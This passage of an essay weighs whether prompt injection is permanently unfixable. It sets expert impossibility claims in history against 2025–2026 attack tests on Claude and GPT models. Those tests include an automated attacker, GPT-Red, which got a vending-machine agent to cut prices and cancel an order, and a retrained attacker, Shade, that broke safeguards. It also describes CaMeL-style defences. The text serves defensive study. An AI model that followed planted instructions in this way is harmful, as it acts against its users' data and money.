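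The committee wrote that nobody could rule out machine translation arriving quickly, but that this was "very unlikely". It also printed a letter from Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible one day but thought nobody could say when. The committee agreed that scientists should continue the work, but without expecting any practical benefit in the foreseeable future. Its position combined a "no known method" claim with a forecast about the near term.

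Before the report's publication, Pierce added a statement recommending $2.5 to $3 million a year for research on computers and language, for fear that the report on its own would lead the government to cut off that work along with machine translation. Nelson (1967), covering the report for *Science*, thought it might leave the field with the "wilted elegance of a pressed flower". The government largely stopped funding machine translation for about twenty years. Hutchins writes that the public and other scientists took the report to mean that machine translation was hopeless, and that researchers learned to keep quiet about their interest in it.

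Hutchins also thinks people exaggerate the report's effect. Some American projects continued into the 1970s, and the Georgetown University project, whose system the committee criticised, had already lost its funding in 1963. He faults the committee for considering only the needs of American scientists and agencies, while researchers in Europe and Japan kept making progress.

ALPAC's statement was a good forecast, since machine translation did not arrive quickly. Prószéky, in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*, dates the turning point to the 1990s, when researchers gained access to large collections of text. Systems could then learn from real translations instead of relying on rules that linguists wrote by hand. People now translate web pages for free, which refutes the claim that machine translation is hopeless. ALPAC appears on lists of failed predictions because that claim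 is attributed to it, but the committee never wrote it.

### The perceptron controversy

In the other famous case, people gave a guess the authority of a theorem. The case concerns the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell University in the late 1950s. A perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights when its output is wrong.

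A perceptron with only one layer of adjustable weights can't learn some very simple rules. One is "exclusive or", which means outputting yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b*, and suppose the perceptron outputs yes when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold *t*. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output should be no, so *t* must be at least 0. With one input on, the output should be yes, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so any weights that get those cases right also produce a yes when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

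Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved deeper results of this kind in their book *Perceptrons* (1969), for example about recognising whether a drawing is in one piece. Rosenblatt had already written about several of these limits. Researchers knew that networks with more layers could get round them in principle, but nobody had a good way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about that, only an "intuitive judgement" that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile, and they said that finding out whether they were right was an important research problem.

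According to Olazaran, a sociologist who studied the controversy, people took the book to have shown that neural networks could make no further progress and AI researchers had to abandon them. Supporters of neural networks protested, including David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, who replied in 1970 that the one-layer perceptron was only a first step. He added that people are bad at some of the same tasks, since nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots.

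They lost the argument anyway. Olazaran attributes this to the rise of symbolic AI rather than to the proofs. Symbolic AI, a rival approach that manipulates symbols by explicit rules, had its own funding and authority by then. Neural network researchers were also struggling with their machines. Before the slide projector broke, one machine, Minos, had trained for 75 rounds to classify 75 pictures of map symbols and was still getting about five wrong each round.

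*Historical sociology of neural network research* (Olazaran-Rodriguez, 1991) describes the controversy as closed in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. By then researchers were using backpropagation, a method that works out how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to an error. Today's language models are networks of this kind. Minsky and Papert guessed wrong, although their theorems are still true.

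The summary of Wong's talk at Dagstuhl made a similar jump, from a proof about a one-layer model to a claim of "architectural inevitability". When a proof is said to rule out a defence, it matters how many layers the model in the proof has.

The perceptron story has become a little too neat. Olazaran argues that the history of the debate was rewritten after neural networks revived, and Papert, in an essay reprinted as Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, compared the standard version to something like a fairy tale in which he had a part. People easily remember and repeat a story about one wrong book holding back a science for twenty years, but they don't tell such stories about experts who correctly said that something wouldn't work.

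### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematical conjectures are cleaner test cases because a proof settles who was right. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitable square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Most mathematicians assumed for the next 80 years that he was right, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

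In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. It found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like *n* to a fixed power greater than 1. Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof, as The Decoder reports in *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*.

In October, computer scientists learned that an assumption they had used for years was false. It concerns a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of conditions, each involving three of the switches, in which you must find out whether any setting satisfies all the conditions. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that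 researchers had derived many other results from the hypothesis, all of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this problem is hard too". OpenAI and Anthropic both published disproofs. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports a simpler one from a month later.

Nobody can solve these puzzles any faster as a result. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the better of the algorithm's two versions simply tries every setting unless the puzzle's size is a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a puzzle that large. Anyone who had relied on the impossibility claim in practice was therefore safe, even though the claim was false.

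In November OpenAI released results on two old problems about linear programming, which means finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. People had known an efficient method since 1979, but the number of steps it needed grew with the number of digits in the data. OpenAI's model found a method that avoids this. Whether such a method existed had been an open question for 47 years, and the mathematician Steve Smale put it on his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

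The other problem was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans in a linear program form a many-sided shape, usually in many dimensions, and the conjecture was that a fairly short path along the edges always connects any two corners. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some specialists expected the conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most wouldn't have bet either way. In February 2026, Natura's *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* proved a related statement about a different kind of path. OpenAI's model then showed that the original conjecture was false.

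That disproof is itself an impossibility result: the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, can't be fast in every case if it moves strictly from corner to corner along the edges. But engineers get around this theorem too by dropping one of its assumptions. Huiberts points out that real software doesn't move strictly along the edges. It uses tricks such as changing the problem's limits very slightly, and she and her colleagues had already proved that a version with this trick is fast.

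The experts' record in these cases is mixed. Most were wrong about Erdős's conjecture, but they sensibly declined to guess about the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. On the same day that OpenAI disproved the Hirsch conjecture, it also proved the sunflower conjecture, which is about patterns in collections of sets. Kalai had run open online collaborations on both problems (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*).

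The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue from early October, has a similar mixture. It includes a way to multiply large numbers faster than a limit two mathematicians had conjectured in 1971, but also several new proofs that certain problems are hard. It can't be used to calculate a success rate because it doesn't list the problems the model failed to solve.

### What a long search is worth

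All this weakens arguments from "no known method", because it shows that a solution can go unfound for a long time even when the means to find it already exist. The tools behind the unit distance result weren't new, although nobody seems to have applied them to that problem before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who helped explain the proof, told the magazine that AI systems can keep going for longer in difficult territory without getting overwhelmed.

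The more thorough a failed search was, the more it should count. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a method exists. Failure should lower your estimate to 9 per cent if the search had a 90 per cent chance of finding a method that exists, but only to 33 per cent if it had a 50 per cent chance. Mathematicians who believed Erdős had little reason to look for counterexamples, so eighty years without one does not show that the search was thorough. Researchers have been trying to stop prompt injection only since 2022. Many have worked on patching existing models, and fewer on building a different kind of model.

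The comparison with mathematics has limits, and they mostly favour the pessimists. A proved theorem stays proved, but a defence has to survive new attacks, and attackers have AI too. A defence also has to work for every prompt, while an attacker needs only one that succeeds, just as disproving Erdős's conjecture took only one clever construction. AI that is good at finding counterexamples might therefore help attackers first. However, the new method for linear programming works for every linear program, so AI can also find methods that work in every case. The harder obstacle may be that "never follow a malicious instruction" doesn't yet have an exact meaning, as "solve every linear program" does.

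### The claims nobody remembers

People retell cases like these because the experts were wrong, so the cases don't show how often experts are wrong. If experts said 1,000 things were impossible and were wrong about 50 of them, a book about those 50 would give the impression that experts are always wrong.

Correct claims that something is impossible are easy to find. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems: squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle. Nobody could yet prove that any of these was impossible, but the Academy was right about all four. Physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion, in the 1840s. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody can double the cube or trisect every angle with a ruler and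 compass, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved the same for squaring the circle in 1882.

The Academy had advantages that the Dagstuhl participants lacked. People had been trying to solve the geometry problems for about two thousand years, and everybody agreed on what would count as a solution.

Adversarial examples are a long-lived problem in computer security. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to a picture can make an image classifier mistake it for something else entirely. Researchers proposed many defences, and others broke most of them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a single leading conference and broke six completely and one partially. The problem was still unsolved at the end of the decade, so a prediction in 2013 that it would last that long would have been right.

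By 2024 the best models correctly classified about 74 per cent of the pictures in a standard test while under attack, compared with almost none for an undefended model. Real attackers have more freedom than those in the test, who could change each pixel only slightly, but this is still a large improvement, and it would have been wrong to predict that defences would make no progress. Adversarial examples so far fit "never complete" well. They are probably the closest precedent for prompt injection, since both involve a neural network and an attacker who chooses its input.

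Other security problems have lasted even longer because not everyone uses the known solutions. Attackers have been using SQL injection since the late 1990s, and it still works because some developers don't use parameterised queries, which stop it. The Morris worm of 1988 spread partly by writing more data into a program's memory than the program had set aside. Attackers still exploit that kind of mistake, even though many programming languages prevent it. How long a problem has lasted is therefore weak evidence that it has no solution.

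### A rough base rate

To calculate a base rate, someone would have to collect every claim of impossibility made in a field over some period, without knowing how the claims turned out, and then count how many failed. Each sense of "unfixable" would need a separate count. Claims that rest on a proof or a law of physics almost never fail as stated, though people often apply them to cases they don't cover. "No known method" is usually true when experts say it but can stop being true at any time. Researchers took about 17 years to adopt a good way of training networks with several layers, around 30 to find the new approach to machine translation, and 47 to solve the linear programming problem. These searches all succeeded, so they can't show what share of searches do.

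When experts say that something cannot be done but offer no proof, the best available estimate of how often they are wrong is Tetlock's 15 per cent. That figure comes from predictions with deadlines in politics and economics, where events don't depend on anyone inventing anything. A claim that something will never happen must fail at least as often as the same claim with a deadline, because extra time can only add failures. The forecasts of AI progress suggest that the error rate could be higher in a field moving this fast, and the Academy's four correct verdicts suggest that it could be much lower for tasks people have attempted for centuries. Someone who knew only that a group of experts had called a technical problem permanently unsolvable might start with a 15 per cent chance that they were wrong, and should not be surprised if the true rate were half or double that.

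## What attack tests have shown since the meeting

The Dagstuhl claim is partly a prediction, which we can now compare with a year of tests. If language models will always be vulnerable to determined adversaries, skilled attackers with plenty of attempts should have kept succeeding after November 2025. Testers measure this with an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. This rate means little unless you also know how many attempts the attacker had.

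### The evidence in November 2025

Results available around the time of the seminar favoured the pessimists. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published a month earlier, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

Ten days after the seminar ended, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted prompt injection better than its rivals. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers still succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

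A model's resistance to attack also depended on its task. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its next model, Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. VentureBeat noted that added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1 per cent.

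### Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. By then the company had retired the Gray Swan test it used for Opus 4.5, because recent Claude models were scoring at or near the maximum. It switched to a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 prompt injections in 28 scenarios. Competitors in a public contest wrote the injections to make AI agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making payments. Gray Swan kept the ones that worked on several models.

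Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts on this benchmark succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, 5.5 per cent against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But people had found these attacks by trying them on other models, so someone who spent the same effort on Opus 5 itself would probably have succeeded more often.

The 63 per cent for Opus 4.5 and the 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 don't establish a trend, because the attacks, the scenarios and the number of attempts were all different. A single model's score can also change a lot between versions of one benchmark. Anthropic reported in a later system card that, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 4.8 per cent.

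It is safer to compare two models on the same test. The July system card has three such comparisons, in which the attacks were stronger or the attacker had more attempts. These are the results without added safeguards:

| Type of task | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% of attempts; 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 7.14% of attempts; 7 of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios |
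| Browsing the web | 10 | 31.5% of attempts; 81 of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios |

The rate per attempt fell by a factor of eight or more in all three. But newer models haven't always been more secure. Anthropic had found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings. Its Sonnet 5 came out before Opus 5 but did better in the browser test, where only 0.93 per cent of attempts against it succeeded.

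Anthropic also ran the browser test with two safeguards. One checks incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it, and the other blocks dangerous actions. With both on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* leads with this result, but the safeguards account for much of it. With the older Opus 4.8, they cut the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 81 to one.

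Later models have improved further on some tests. On the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0 per cent of the time, compared with 9.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. However, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison, so a model can improve against one kind of attack while getting worse at refusing harmful requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, both in November: Fable 5.2, announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and GPT-6.2.

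### GPT-Red

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and it spent the following months building a better attacker. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the result, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models and keeps for internal use. GPT-Red learned by playing against a varied group of defending models in simulated tasks. It earned a reward when it made a defender fail, for example by getting the defender to follow a planted instruction. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and still finishing the task. As they improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

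Training GPT-Red this way used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of the same kind. GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of a set of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

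OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The largest version, Sol, failed on 0.05 per cent of what OpenAI calls GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI also checked that the model had kept its general abilities and was not simply refusing legitimate requests more often.

The 0.05 per cent figure is less relevant to the Dagstuhl claim than it looks, because OpenAI uses "direct" injection to mean a user's attempt to override instructions that rank above the user's own, which is closer to a jailbreak. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks on Sol succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time on average, about 75 times as often, when the malicious instructions were in emails, web pages or other outside material.

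The order of events also favoured the defender. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to train GPT-5.6, so only GPT-5.6 could adapt to the other. The result shows that a model can learn to resist a very strong attacker that has stopped learning. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do much better. OpenAI reports that it kept finding new threats that could break existing models as it scaled up this kind of training, and it plans to build stronger versions of GPT-Red.

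The GPT-5.6 results are another reason not to combine benchmarks. In OpenAI's tests of planted instructions, Luna, another version of GPT-5.6, did better than Sol, with attacks on Luna succeeding 2.94 per cent of the time. But in Gray Swan's test, attackers with 15 attempts beat Luna 43.9 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as they beat Sol.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate on one attempt can still mean a high risk if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

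1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For Opus 4.5, where *p* was 4.7 per cent, the formula gives 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent. The formula overestimates because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one. In an extreme case, attacks might succeed 47 per cent of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The single-attempt rate would still be 4.7 per cent, but 100 attempts would succeed in only 10 per cent of scenarios.

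Something similar happened when Opus 5 operated a computer. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If all 14 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the formula predicts that attackers would have broken about nine of them.

### When no attack succeeds

A success rate of zero in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

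p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For the 129 browser scenarios, the bound is about 2.3 per cent. If attackers could break more than that share of similar scenarios, a test with no successes would be quite surprising. Each scenario involved ten attempts, but counting all 1,290 as separate trials would make the bound too low, because attempts on the same scenario are not independent.

In a larger, public test, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant some secrets and challenged people to extract them by sending it email. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, with a short list of rules against revealing the secrets or running commands because of an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded.

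With zero successes in 6,000 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.05 per cent. At that rate, an attacker with 10,000 independent attempts would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The contest proposed earlier for the Dagstuhl participants would allow 500 attackers 10,000 attempts each, or five million in total. To have an even chance of withstanding them all, an assistant would need a failure rate of less than about one in seven million.

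### Attackers who learn

Both calculations assume that attacks are drawn at random from a fixed set, but an adaptive attacker can change that set. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.2 per cent chance of success, and learning from each failure raises the chance by another 0.2 percentage points. The chance of success within 15 attempts is then about 22 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for an attacker who learns nothing.

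The upper bound for zero successes has a similar weakness, because it applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Irarrázaval's challengers made an average of three attempts each. Their failure is good evidence about casual attackers but little evidence about someone who would spend months on the problem.

Gray Swan has shown how much test results depend on the attacker. For the 40 coding scenarios, it used an automated attacker called Shade, which it had trained on those scenarios. When Gray Swan retested Opus 5 after the model's release, 2.68 per cent of Shade's attempts succeeded. It then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer, on a wider variety of attacks. In the same scenarios, 91 per cent of the new version's attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, including at least one in every scenario.

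In some of these attacks, a separate safeguard against cyberattacks diverted requests to the older Opus 4.8, which is more vulnerable. But Anthropic confirms that the stronger Shade also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Switching on the safeguard that checks incoming text lowered the success rate to 18 per cent of attempts, though Shade still broke every scenario. Shade had 200 attempts, and an attacker with that success rate needs five or six on average.

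Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than real life, because real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target works and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. That is a fair point about a criminal who sends the same email to a million people, but it is less reassuring about the determined adversaries in the Dagstuhl claim. A government could build a copy of a company's agent and practise on it, as GPT-Red practised on the simulated vending machine.

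The result for Fable 5.1 is more encouraging. The stronger Shade succeeded on 57 per cent of attempts, but every success came from a request that the cyberattack safeguard had diverted to Opus 4.8. No attack worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That result may overstate the model's security, because the safeguard may have diverted the most effective attacks. The diversions also show that a safeguard against one danger can make another worse.

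### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

All these tests measure how often an attacker can fool the model. Another approach is to assume that the attacker will succeed and design the application so that a fooled model can't do much harm. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in March 2025, eight months before the seminar. Its authors include Shumailov, who gave the seminar's opening talk, and Carlini.

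Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the budget to the new accountant, whose address is in yesterday's meeting notes. CaMeL divides the work between two models and an ordinary program:

1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program with three steps: open the notes, find the address, and send the budget there.
2. The second model reads the notes and extracts the address. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
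3. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks every action against security rules.

Text planted in the notes can't add a step such as deleting files, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the notes. The planted text might still get the second model to return the wrong address. A security rule can prevent harm here by letting the assistant send the budget only to people who already have permission to read it, or by making the assistant ask the user first.

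Making the planted text more persuasive doesn't help an attacker get past this protection. But the protection works only if the interpreter runs correctly and someone has written the right rules. It also covers only actions and the movement of data, so the lemonade trick would still work.

The design makes assistants somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing email and making bank payments, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for the same kind of agent without the defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, making it more expensive to run. It performs worst when the steps of a task depend on something the assistant hasn't read yet, as when a user says "do whatever my boss's email asks". And if the security rules require users' permission too often, people may start clicking "yes" without reading.

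Other researchers have tried to reduce these drawbacks. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, also labels data by its source, but lets the model revise its plan as it works. Once untrusted text could have influenced the plan, FIDES restricts what the agent may do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the original idea to agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. Before the agent looks at anything, the planning model writes a complete plan with branches for what the agent might find. These agents kept at most 57 per cent of the best models' performance, and misleading content could still make them follow the wrong branch.

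A company can already get a strong security guarantee for a narrow task by giving up a modest amount of functionality, but for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer, it would still have to give up a lot. Anthropic's two safeguards take less functionality away from the user, but they rely on models recognising an attack, so they offer no guarantee.

### Willison and Schneier on the improvement

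Irarrázaval's result surprised Willison, who named prompt injection. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) wrote that AI companies' training does appear to make these attacks much harder. He still wouldn't use an AI system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts had failed.

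Willison (2026) also quoted a more enthusiastic verdict from Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and was more excited by this than by any of its other scores. Cherny works for Anthropic, which sells the model, and the system card only partly supports his claim. Without added safeguards, Opus 5 was the most secure Claude model on the Gray Swan benchmark and when operating a computer, but Sonnet 5 did better in coding and browsing.

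Bruce Schneier has changed his emphasis more. In August 2025 he wrote that no AI agents were secure against these attacks and that most developers were pretending the problem didn't exist (quoted in Willison, 2025). Eleven months later, he wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) that developers were getting "much better at blocking it in specific cases", though he still called preventing it "impossible in the general case".

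A reader replied to Schneier that the paper he relied on is about jailbreaks and doesn't prove that prompt injection can't be prevented. The reader added that other designs seem possible. The reader has a point, since none of the five theorems discussed earlier proves that either. But Schneier's two statements are consistent, because developers can keep blocking more attacks without ever being able to block all of them.

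### The four senses after a year

These results most weaken the claim that the problem is unfixable in the sense of "no known method". If a fix means preventing a planted instruction from triggering certain actions, CaMeL is a known method, and it was already available when the participants met. If it means making attacks rarer, developers now know that training against a strong automated attacker helps a great deal. They still have no method that makes a general-purpose agent secure while leaving it free to read anything and act on what it reads.

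The results are mixed for the claim that a fix is "impossible in the present design". Developers achieved most of the gains in 2026 by improving training and adding safeguards, without a new kind of model that keeps instructions and data apart. It was therefore wrong to think that the present design left little room for improvement. The results are still consistent with the narrower claim that a model of this design will always have some failures, since testers found successful attacks on all the models discussed here.

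"Never complete" fits the data best, and it is consistent with the theorems that allow failures to become rare but not to disappear. The results don't bear on "impossible in principle", because attacks that succeed on today's models don't show that every possible system must fail, and a test in which all attacks fail would leave countless other attacks untried.

The prediction has held up so far for determined adversaries. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in at least 35 of the 40 coding scenarios against every model in Anthropic's comparison, with or without the safeguard that checks incoming text. A better test would train an attacker like Shade or GPT-Red directly against the newest model, with all of that model's safeguards on and no older model answering in its place.

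## How far to change your mind

Most people who hear that language models can never be secured will not read the theorems or rerun the attacks, so they have to decide how much to rely on the people who have. Philosophers disagree about how much to defer to experts.

### The case for deference

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for a strong form of deference, in which your own opinion on almost any question should count for no more than that of one other person equally well placed to judge.

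Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about a particular tree. Adam is 80 per cent sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 per cent sure. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either of them and should settle on 60 per cent. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same. If Adam then moved back toward 80 because of the shape of the leaves, he would be counting the leaves twice, since they were part of his reason for saying 80.

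Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses a horse race to reach a similar conclusion. You and a friend, an equally good judge, watch a close finish. You think horse A won, and your friend thinks horse B did. If you stayed 70 per cent sure that you were right, you would have to treat the race as evidence that you are the better judge, although all you have learned is that you disagree. After enough races like this, you could conclude that you were a far better judge than your friend without anyone checking a result, which Elga considers absurd.

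*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) gives an example with higher stakes. Two doctors examine the same patient and discuss the case thoroughly. One is 65 per cent confident in one diagnosis, and the other is 65 per cent confident in its rival. The first doctor's diagnosis calls for an excruciatingly painful treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe that treatment while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's opinion equally well.

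These examples involve equals, but few readers know as much about LLM security as the Dagstuhl participants. Lewis compares an ordinary person's judgement on an expert subject to a sundial, and the experts' judgement to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds practically nothing. His rule of thumb is to find the right group of experts, believe what they agree on, and have little confidence in any answer if they disagree.

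It can be hard to tell which experts to defer to. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether bombs could become many orders of magnitude more powerful. Specialists in explosives would generally have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The Dagstuhl claim has a similar problem. Security researchers are the right people to ask whether today's defences work, but whether anyone will design a model that keeps instructions apart from data is partly a question for model designers. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta attended, so deferring to the participants would leave out many of them.

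### The case for judging the argument yourself

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines that you are a mathematician who has proved a famous conjecture. You show the proof to your colleagues one at a time, and each of them wrongly declares it unsound. Kelly thinks you should become less confident, because you know that you sometimes make mistakes and their verdicts suggest that you have made one. But he would also count the proof itself, which is very strong evidence. He objects to splitting the difference because the result then depends only on what each person believes, not on the evidence they were judging.

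He accepts that if enough peers disagree with you, their opinions can far outweigh the original evidence. But in his example, you consult your colleagues separately and keep them from influencing each other, whereas the Dagstuhl participants spent a week together.

Deference can also undermine itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes you should give your peers' opinions equal weight, so anyone who does believe it should lose confidence in it when they learn that others reject it. *More hope for conciliationism* reports that views of this kind have received mostly negative attention since the early papers. Lewis admits the difficulty and proposes deferring about everything except whether to defer, a solution he calls inelegant.

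In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that you can sometimes predict where experts will go wrong from what they stand to gain by being right. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan. After reading economics blogs, he concluded that the bank's policy was costing Japan trillions of dollars and that the people in charge had little to gain personally from correcting it. The bank later changed its policy, and he cites the growth that followed as confirmation, but this is weak evidence because Japan's economy had also grown in 2012, before the change.

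Still, his question about incentives helps show which parts of the Dagstuhl claim to trust. Anyone who found a reliable defence against prompt injection would become famous and could sell it to every AI company, so if an easy one existed, someone would probably have found it. But hardly anyone gains from judging correctly whether the problem will always exist. A researcher who says "always" will attract more attention than one who says "for at least ten years", and nobody will check in 2060 whether the prediction was right.

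Lewis has a good reply to people who dismiss experts on such grounds: "How are you better?" A reader who thinks the participants were overconfident probably has no record of predicting developments in computer security either. The sensible correction is toward the rate at which such claims have failed in the past, rather than toward the reader's own hunch.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

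Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based* that outsiders can rely on a consensus when the best explanation for it is that the experts know something, rather than that they were lucky, biased or protecting a common interest. He proposes three conditions, each of which is a matter of degree.

One condition is that the experts mean the same thing by the statement they endorse. In 1994, a United Nations conference in Cairo adopted a document on population that used terms such as "family planning" and "women's empowerment". According to a study that Miller cites, the agreement worked partly because delegates could interpret those terms differently. The Dagstuhl sentence meets this condition poorly, since participants could have accepted it in any of four senses of "unfixable".

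Another condition is that several kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion and nobody is ignoring evidence against it. Whether this condition is met depends on the conclusion. Attack tests and the argument about mixing instructions with data both support the claim that most defences in November 2025 were inadequate. But neither can show what future designs will be able to do, and CaMeL, which limits what a hijacked agent can do, was already public.

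The last condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by many types of study, but tobacco companies paid for all of them. The Dagstuhl participants came from universities and companies with varied interests, which is reassuring, but most worked in Europe and many read the same literature. Experts also sometimes hide their disagreements. Miller describes a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences in which geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe levels of radiation, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject. Nothing suggests that anyone did this at Dagstuhl.

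Forty is also a small number for this purpose. A scholarly work quoted by the blog Vridar (2025) suggests that a consensus is usually large enough if it includes hundreds of people in different places, institutions and professions. If only a handful of experts are competent to judge, they may well be right, but outsiders have to follow their reasoning rather than rely on the agreement alone.

As with the police identity parades, a few dissenters can make agreement more convincing. Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, considers 100 experts, of whom you already know that at least 51 accept a theory. The other 49 may have judged it for themselves, or they may have simply gone along with the majority, which he calls groupthink. If *g* is the probability of groupthink, the likelihood ratio for any particular split among the experts is

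[P(split | groupthink) × g + P(split | theory true, no groupthink) × (1 − g)] / [P(split | groupthink) × g + P(split | theory false, no groupthink) × (1 − g)].

The same groupthink term appears in the numerator and denominator, so the larger it is, the closer the ratio comes to 1 and the weaker the split is as evidence.

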